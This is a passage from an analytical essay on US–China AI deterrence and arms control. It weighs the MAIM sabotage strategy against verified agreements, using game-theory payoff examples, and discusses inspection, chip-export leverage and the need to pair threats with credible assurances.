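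Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. This is a sensible place because a recursion could suddenly turn a small lead into a large one. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a recursion that makes research ten times faster. At that speed, a country that began six months before its rival would make five years of ordinary progress before the rival started.

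However, Delaney calls even this threshold fuzzy. A company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time. Its staff might stop writing code, then stop choosing experiments, and later stop reading most of the results. A foreign intelligence agency would have to decide which of these changes had crossed the line, probably without seeing any of them directly.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, raises a different problem, that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years, and that inspections would let governments agree on an earlier line with more room for error. An earlier line would help, but it would also forbid more of the research that companies want to do.

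Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

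These examples show that a vague threat can work, but they are easier cases than AI. Russia loses little by keeping its aircraft well away from the border. A country that stayed well away from automated AI research would fall behind less cautious rivals in growth and military strength. Both countries would probably do as much of this research as they thought the other would tolerate, and each might guess wrong. A vague threat could therefore deter a sudden dash for superintelligence much better than a slow advance.

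Mazarr thinks a slow advance is more likely. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. If he is right, a rival would rarely have grounds for an attack, but it would also have less to fear. MAIM is best suited to progress that is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for it to notice and respond.

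### Stopping a project or delaying it

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country, because the country could rebuild its data centres, move training to other sites, or spread it across many smaller ones. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects rely on hardware worth billions of dollars and on fragile supply chains, which powerful states could block for months or years.

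A delay of months might be enough. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so Delaney's minimum delay of six months would cancel the American lead if Chinese research continued. It would do less for safety, because two evenly matched competitors might then race harder. A delay does the most good if both countries use it to negotiate.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which Mazarr wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raises a more basic objection. A country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

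Whether this is right depends on what a country gets for stopping. If its rival stops too, both get C, which is much better than a damaged project and a hostile rival. If the rival keeps working, the country that stopped gets S, and the RAND objection holds. A compute threat therefore has to come with the same assurance that an agreement needs, that a country which stops will not be the only one to do so.

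Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to stop. Such a country would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it fortified its data centres and rejected inspections, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

The claim about costs is reasonable, but fortifying data centres reveals little about a country's intentions. A frightened country would do it as well as an aggressive one, especially after a rival had announced that it was preparing to attack them. Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersing American AI infrastructure as part of a plan to reduce the risk of war. A government that treated fortification as proof of aggression would repeat Senator Connally's mistake about the NATO treaty.

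### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A country that sabotages a nuclear power has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. Washington could further discourage sabotage by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

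Delaney also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might mistake a serious threat for a bluff. Custom weakens the threat too, because training an AI model is a normal business activity, while firing missiles at another country's data centres is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments realise what superintelligence could do. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Data centres show some sign of becoming military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though neither country has nuclear weapons.

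Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that a government can begin with small acts of sabotage and escalate gradually, which would show it was serious without starting a war. This makes the early, milder steps believable. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks with little encouragement.

But quiet sabotage makes a poor warning. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends covert attacks partly because they can pass for ordinary technical faults, which limits the diplomatic damage. A company that blames a failed training run on a fault will fix the fault and try again. To warn the company's government that it has crossed a line, the attacker has to reveal itself and risk the retaliation it had hoped to avoid.

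### An example of sabotage after a breakout

Gan's baseline payoffs (again C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6) can show how these risks combine, given a few assumptions that come from neither Gan nor the MAIM literature. One country has kept its promise but discovers, too late to catch up by racing, that its rival has not. If it waits, it gets 0.6. If it attacks, war may follow, which is worth 0 to both sides. If there is no war, the sabotage works half the time and restores an even race, worth 1.0. If the sabotage fails, the attacker still gets 0.6.

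An attack that does not lead to war is therefore worth 0.8 on average. If the chance of war is v, attacking is better than waiting when

0.8(1 − v) > 0.6

This is true only if v is below 25 percent. At 30 percent, a rational government would accept defeat rather than attack, and a rival that knew this could ignore the threat.

Suppose the chance of war is 20 percent, so that the threat is just believable. A cheat that escapes discovery gets 3.2. A cheat that suffers an attack gets 0 if there is a war. If there is no war, it gets 1.0 or 3.2 with equal probability, an average of 2.1. The attack therefore leaves it with 0.8 × 2.1, or 1.68. If d is the chance of discovery, cheating does not pay when

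2.5 ≥ 3.2(1 − d) + 1.68d

The lowest d that satisfies this is about 46 percent. In Gan's game, a threat to resume racing needed a 32 percent chance of timely discovery. The sabotage threat needs a higher chance because sabotage fails half the time. The two figures cover different periods, since an attack might still work after it was too late to race. But a country that relies on sabotage still has to find the project, so it needs spies or inspectors at least as much as a country that relies on an agreement.

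The result depends heavily on how well sabotage works.

| Chance that sabotage works | Highest chance of war at which attacking beats waiting | Discovery needed to deter cheating if the chance of war is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14% | The threat is not believable |
| 50% | 25% | 46% |
| 75% | 33% | 36% |
| 100% | 40% | 29% |

A greater danger of war makes the cheat fear an attack more, but makes the other country less willing to launch one. If sabotage works half the time, the threat works only when the chance of discovery is at least 64 percent with no danger of war, or at least 43 percent with a 25 percent danger. If the danger of war is above 25 percent, the threat doesn't work at any chance of discovery.

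Defenders of MAIM could object that 0.6 is far too high a value for losing. If a government considered domination by its rival no better than war, S would be 0, and it would attack unless war was certain to follow. The case for MAIM rests on this assumption, and an adviser who accepts it should take the threats much more seriously. But leaders who have kept out of wars between nuclear powers for decades may not consider the two equally bad when war is an immediate danger and domination is still a forecast.

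So far the example has assumed that the attacker knows whether its rival is cheating. Suppose instead that it might attack an honest country, and that doing so would end the agreement and, unless it caused a war, begin a race. The attacker's payoff would then fall from 2.5 to 0.8, a loss of 1.7. Against a real cheat, attacking is worth 0.64 and waiting is worth 0.6, a gain of only 0.04. The attacker should therefore wait unless it is about 98 percent sure that its rival is cheating. Even if losing is as bad as war, it should be 81 percent sure. Arnold's problem of observation is therefore closely connected to the problem of credibility, because a government with doubtful evidence has good reason not to act.

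The cheating state might also rebuild. If holding it back took an attack every six months, and each attack carried an independent 20 percent chance of war, the chance of war would reach 36 percent after two attacks and 74 percent after six attacks over three years. A government willing to attack once might not accept the risk of attacking repeatedly.

Both countries would take greater risks if control were worth more. If it is worth 8 instead of 4, Gan's formulas give 4.3, 6.4, 2.2 and 0.6. With the same 20 percent chance of war, the chance of discovery would have to reach 71 percent to deter a breakout. The other country would prefer attacking to waiting even if the chance of war were as high as 57 percent. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, countries are more likely to mean their threats against compute, but those threats are also more likely to fail and to end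 in war.

### The pressure to strike early

A country that waits for better evidence before attacking a rival's AI project may wait too long. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first could use it to prevent the attack, so a threat to sabotage a finished project is worthless. The attacker must therefore act before the project is finished, when the evidence is weakest. They fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and has good reason to assume the worst.

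Arnold describes how this could escalate. If Washington thinks Beijing is about to attack its data centres, it may decide to attack first, and Beijing can reason the same way. This part of the argument seems too strong, because destroying a rival's data centres does not destroy its missiles or its hackers, so the rival could still strike back at American data centres. A first strike against nuclear forces is tempting because it might disarm the enemy, but a strike on compute would not do that unless the AI in those data centres is already running the enemy's weapons.

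The pressure to strike before a project becomes safe from attack is harder to dismiss. A country that sees its rival building an underground data centre knows it will no longer be able to threaten the project once the centre is finished. Better computer security could have a similar effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to MAIM because mutual threats would slow both countries down, whereas each country in a race tries to slow only its rival. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

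Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this problem, so they want an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. Each side would then also need a way to check that the other was complying. Companies also improve their security for ordinary reasons, such as keeping their models from criminals, and a rival could not easily tell these improvements from preparations for a breakout.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that countries would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if nobody had written about deterrence, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would make those attacks less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports the first point, warning that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Delaney thinks attacks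 on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

Barnett and Scher's comparison of four possible futures suggests that threats against a rival's compute could be better than an unrestrained race without being better than an agreement that both sides kept. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as medium under mutual threats of sabotage, but high if the United States races to dominate the field. They rate the danger of war as high in both cases. Their preferred future, an internationally coordinated halt, gets a low rating for both dangers, though they work for MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, and they admit that it would be difficult to achieve.

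Some of MAIM's measures would also add to the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, and they want governments to expand their means of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this self-defence and say the real aggressor is the country seeking total dominance. But both governments would probably describe their own AI projects as defensive, and a country that believed this about its own project would see the other's preparations as aggression, as in Jervis's spiral model.

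### Punishing an attack and preventing a project

The name MAIM suggests a comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack so that its rival won't consider the attack worth launching.

Tan expresses this with a formula. Let V be what a country would gain from a successful nuclear first strike, D the damage it would suffer if the enemy retaliated, I the cost of launching the strike, and π the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they could be used. The strike is worthwhile only if

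V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is small enough to ignore, a strike with an even chance of success is rational only if the prize is worth more than the damage, D. With a 10 percent chance, the prize has to be worth nine times the damage. More destructive weapons increase D and so make a rational country less willing to attack. Tan argues that this restraint disappears in a race to AGI, because the winner dominates the loser so completely that nobody can retaliate.

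MAIM is meant to solve that problem by having states act before anyone wins, which changes what each side has to protect and how the strategy can fail.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival judges too dangerous |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Delays or stops the project |
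| What each side protects | Enough weapons to retaliate | Its means of sabotage |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its cities | Its AI data centres |
| What happens if it waits too long | It can still retaliate | It may lose for good |

The last row is the most important. During the Cold War, a government that received a doubtful warning of attack could wait, because its submarines and protected missiles would survive to retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by doing so.

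Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which they present as a teaching aid. They say MAIM does not rely on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who attacked it, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to begin. They also argue that MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until governments could move to something with better verification, whereas nuclear deterrence has had to last for generations.

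This answers the complaint that MAIM does not resemble MAD, but it does not supply the stability that secure weapons gave MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. Iran shows that a powerful state will attack a project it fears. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States could. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe the American effort as ongoing, which suggests that sabotage did not solve the problem.

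Mazarr proposes instead that both governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would support the promise with better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, so that no attack could knock out a country's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by his colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), takes a similar approach, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A country whose compute could survive an attack would have less need to act on a doubtful warning, and could resume its own research if its rival cheated.

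Mazarr recommends making a country's AI infrastructure more resilient, partly by hiding and dispersing some of it. This would make an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors can't count chips that a government has hidden. They could still count chips in a protected building, as long as the government declared the building and let them in. Both MAIM and an agreement require that a rival can see a country's data centres, but only MAIM requires that the rival can also destroy them.

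## How much threat an agreement still needs

Suppose the United States and China have signed a limit on frontier AI, and inspectors find a hidden training run in China. Washington could resume racing, withdraw the agreement's benefits, restrict chip exports, sabotage the project or attack it with missiles. Before anyone cheats, an adviser has to decide which of these penalties to prepare.

A penalty is believable if the injured country would still want to carry it out after the violation. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of the Perry World House collection, points out that some threats to retaliate need no special commitment because acting on them would be in the injured country's own interest. Preparing a penalty also affects trust while both countries are complying, and if it frightens an honest rival, it can start the race it was supposed to prevent.

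| Penalty | Would the injured country want to carry it out? | Effect on trust beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Return to racing | Yes, if it finds the violation in time and would rather race than wait | Small, though a reserve of idle chips could also serve a breakout |
| Loss of shared benefits | Not always, because it loses them too | Good, because both countries have more reason to comply |
| Chip export restrictions | Usually, because they slow the cheat, although the seller loses revenue | Good if they depend on compliance, bad if they apply anyway |
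| Sabotage | Only if the risk of war is low | Bad, because an honest rival cannot be sure of escaping it |
| Military force | Rarely, against a nuclear power | Very bad, unless both sides have agreed strict limits on its use |

In Gan's baseline game, a return to racing is a large enough penalty to deter cheating if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of finding a breakout in time, because a side that cheats risks losing 2.2 in payoff to gain 0.7.

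Shared benefits, such as trade in chips or access to each other's markets, would make that loss larger. Suppose they are worth 1.0 to each country and end when either discovers that the other has cheated. A country caught cheating would then lose 3.2, so the chance of timely discovery would need to be only 0.7/3.2, or 22 percent.

A country harmed by a violation might overlook it to keep its share of these benefits. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by letting the benefits lapse unless both governments renew them. Scher and colleagues mention one version, in which new AI chips would stop working without continued approval from several countries. But a country that broke the agreement could also withhold its approval.

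Companies could enforce some of this themselves. In the same Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies with common standards. A company that ignored the standards could lose access to valuable markets. Their proposal is meant to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, but a similar arrangement would give companies their own reason to respect a limit on superintelligence.

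### Why a threat needs a promise

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a warning such as "one more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes that stopping will keep him safe, because someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop.

In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that strong countries are surprisingly bad at coercion. American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, according to the book's introduction. Pauly attributes many failures to an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a country's threat more credible also make its promise not to punish less credible.

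An example with invented probabilities shows how this can happen. Suppose that in Gan's baseline game, sabotage by its rival would lower a country's payoff by 2, whether or not the country had cheated. The country thinks the chance of sabotage is 60 percent if it cheats and 10 percent if it complies. Its expected payoff is then 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0 from cheating and 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3 from complying, so it complies.

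Now the rival plants more malware and rehearses an attack. The country raises its estimate of the chance of an attack to 80 percent if it cheats and 50 percent if it complies. Cheating is worth 1.6 and complying is worth 1.5, so it cheats. The threat is more believable but no longer prevents cheating, because the difference between the two probabilities has to be more than 35 percentage points here, and it has fallen from 50 to 30.

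A government that has prepared to disable its rival's data centres cannot plausibly claim to be harmless. It can only promise to hold back for as long as the rival complies. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this kind of promise from general reassurance, which makes countries seem less threatening to each other.

Beijing would have several reasons to doubt such a promise, including Washington's other demands. Malware planted in Chinese data centres to enforce an AI agreement would also be useful in a crisis over Taiwan. Pauly found that South African leaders in the 1980s saw little point in giving way on nuclear weapons, because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless.

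A promise from the White House also might not bind Congress, an ally or the next president. And compliance can expose a country to new threats, because an adversary could use a list of declared data centres to choose targets. After the Gulf War, Iraq consistently matched its concessions to what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons programmes. Its leaders eventually decided that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions.

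Coercers can ease these doubts. *When Do Threats Work?* describes how the Obama administration kept Iran's missiles and foreign policy out of the nuclear talks, so that Iran could get sanctions relief by making concessions on its nuclear programme alone. In negotiations with Libya, the United States and Britain shared their intelligence on its nuclear purchases, which showed Muammar Qaddafi that he would reveal little they did not already know by confessing.

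These methods would be harder to use with cyberattacks. Washington could withdraw missiles and let Chinese satellites confirm it, but it could not show Beijing its malware without revealing how to remove it. It also could not easily prove that it had removed all the malware. If Washington shared what it knew about a hidden data centre, it might expose the spy who had found the site.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that the credibility of a coercer's assurances depends on its power and its reputation for restraint. American actions in Libya and Iran have not helped that reputation. Eight years after Libya gave up its nuclear programme, American and British air power helped to overthrow Qaddafi. The United States also left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. By then Iran had gone well beyond the deal's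 limits, so it was not being punished while it complied, but Chinese officials could still conclude that an agreement with Washington offers little lasting protection.

### Chip exports as leverage or containment

Washington already uses one of these penalties. As of November 2026, China could buy Nvidia processors up to the H200 under licence, though Bessent said it had ordered few. The Commerce Department had also just restricted remote access to some advanced chips.

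Babic and Wong argue that China's dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage. If so, Washington could offer China more chips in return for restraint and stop selling them after a violation. It would have good reason to carry out this threat because fewer chips would slow China down. But if the export controls are meant to suppress Chinese AI, as China's commerce ministry claims, they would continue whatever China promised.

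Both accounts could be true of different controls. An adviser can test a control by asking whether Washington would lift it if China kept to a limit on frontier AI. No such limit currently exists, so China can't earn relief by keeping to one. In terms of the sabotage example, Beijing expects the penalty to be about equally likely whether it shows restraint or races, so the penalty gives it no reason to show restraint.

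To use the controls as leverage, Washington would have to say which ones it would lift in return for compliance and which it would keep for other reasons, such as slowing Chinese weapons programmes. It would also need Congress to cooperate. Pauly describes how the Reagan administration tried to keep its nuclear demands on South Africa separate from its demands over apartheid, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions.

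Even a clear offer would achieve little if Chinese companies did not want the chips. If they did want them, every chip sold would add to what China could use in a breakout. Renting them chips in American-run data centres would avoid much of this problem, because the owner could cut off access immediately. Mueller says rewards tend to work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour, and renting fits that description better than selling. The November rules restrict this kind of access, so they may have made a valuable bargaining tool harder to use.

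A penalty can also be too severe. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation driving a country into a disastrous war. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer. A complete ban on chips could have a similar effect if Chinese leaders thought they were about to lose the race for good. The agreement should therefore specify how a country that has cheated can regain access to chips.

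The MIRI draft would change the main purpose of export controls to keeping chips away from countries outside the agreement, and China would help enforce them. Chinese officials could more easily accept such controls as something other than containment.

### How much enforcement different proposals include

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement between rational states that prefer mutual restraint probably wouldn't need enforcement. This is nearly right for the Stag Hunt version of Gan's game, in which a country would not benefit from cheating even if it went undetected. But each country still needs enough confidence in the other to begin cooperating.

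But their argument also relies on a threat. They expect a country that pursues superintelligence to come into conflict with its adversaries, and suggest that this prospect "may be enforcement enough". They also doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's payoffs when its survival is at stake. If one country turned out to prefer racing alone, little in their proposal would restrain it except fear of war.

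Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States would promise not to attack China's AI projects. It would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that it did not appear to want to subjugate others. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. He therefore also wants societies that can withstand AI-assisted attacks, and governments that can retaliate in many ways if someone attacks their AI infrastructure.

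The only threat in this plan is against an attack. The plan does not limit frontier development, so it has no penalty for racing and is better suited to preventing a war than to stopping a race.

An agreement could still include many measures that make each country more resilient to its rival's lead. A more resilient country risks less by restraining itself alone. In the Stag Hunt version of Gan's game, if resilience raised the payoff for restraining alone (S) from 0.4 to 0.7, the confidence each country needed that the other would also restrain itself would fall from 67 to 50 percent.

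The MIRI draft has the most detailed set of penalties. A country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. If the executive council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Members should use sabotage and military strikes only as a last resort, after measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans, unless there is no time to try those first.

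The draft is also meant to supply the promise that Schelling and Pauly consider essential. A country that attacks must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It must end the attack once the danger has passed, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues state these rules openly because they think that the agreement depends on deterrence and that clear rules make the threat more effective.

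However, the draft makes it easier to begin an attack than an inspection. A challenge inspection, which checks a suspected site at short notice, needs the consent of every member of the executive council. The United States and China would both be members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. But a country with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could attack without the council's permission, and the council would review the attack afterwards. An accused country should not have this veto. The draft already limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year, which would prevent rivals from abusing inspections that no one can veto.

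To leave the agreement, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Others could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage a government from leaving just before a breakout, but they could also discourage a cautious government from joining, since it would be giving up its chips and its ability to race if the agreement went badly.

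Hendrycks and Khoja want threats to come before the agreement because they expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections.

Pauly's cases give this argument some support. After the Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programme and admitted inspectors under pressure. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq, although nobody had offered it any assurance. But Iran moved the rest of the programme underground and into work it could more easily deny, and it entered negotiations for the 2015 deal only after the threat of an Israeli attack had receded. Fear can therefore push a country to make concessions, but it can also encourage the country to hide part of what it has promised to give up, which would be especially dangerous in an AI agreement.

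In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. They represent the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a country does best by racing alone (T = 4), followed by both holding back (C = 3), both racing (R = 2) and holding back alone (S = 0). They argue that this case misjudges the dangers, which include war, misuse and a gradual loss of human control as well as a sudden takeover by AI, so a government that doubts one danger may still have good reason to hold back.

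They also object that advocates of racing treat the rival's choice as fixed, when one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. Their payoffs can illustrate this, although they warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. If the rival matches a country's choice with probability k, restraining is worth 3k and racing is worth 2k + 4(1 − k), so restraint is better when k is above 80 percent. The rival can match a choice only if it detects that choice in time, so even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, good inspections and a readiness to resume racing could be enough to make restraint the better option.

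### Matching the penalty to the game

The adviser can now choose penalties according to the game each country is playing. The percentages in the table depend on the invented payoffs in Gan's games.

| Game | What assurance must supply | What penalty must stand behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | Enough confidence that the rival will restrain: 67 percent without inspections, or 47 percent with a 20 percent chance of timely discovery | A return to racing, mainly to protect a country that has trusted wrongly. Shared benefits also help, but sabotage is unnecessary |
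| Prisoner's Dilemma | More than a 32 percent chance of timely discovery, confidence that the rival will comply, and a believable promise that a country which complies will escape punishment | An expected loss larger than the gain from racing alone. Start with a return to racing, then add shared benefits and chip restrictions. Consider sabotage only if these are too weak and the risk of war is low |
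| Unknown | Inspections good enough for a Prisoner's Dilemma, and costly steps that reveal what the rival wants | A return to racing, loss of shared benefits and conditional chip restrictions. Keep force as a last resort, with agreed limits on its use |

The two countries may belong in different rows, in which case only one needs deterring. The agreement may still have to apply the same penalties to both, because few governments would accept penalties that applied only to them.

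In a Prisoner's Dilemma, better inspections can take the place of harsher threats. With Gan's baseline payoffs, the penalty for cheating must be at least 0.7 divided by the chance of timely discovery. If that chance is 50 percent, the penalty must be at least 1.4, and a return to racing is enough because the cheat would lose 2.2. If the chance is 20 percent, the penalty must be at least 3.5. The cheat would lose only 3.2 from a return to racing and the loss of shared benefits worth 1.0, so the injured country would need a harsher penalty or better inspections.

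When the adviser doesn't know which game the two countries are in, it should usually pay for the inspections, because they help in both games. Preparing sabotage is riskier, because it could persuade a rival in a Stag Hunt to race when it would otherwise have complied.
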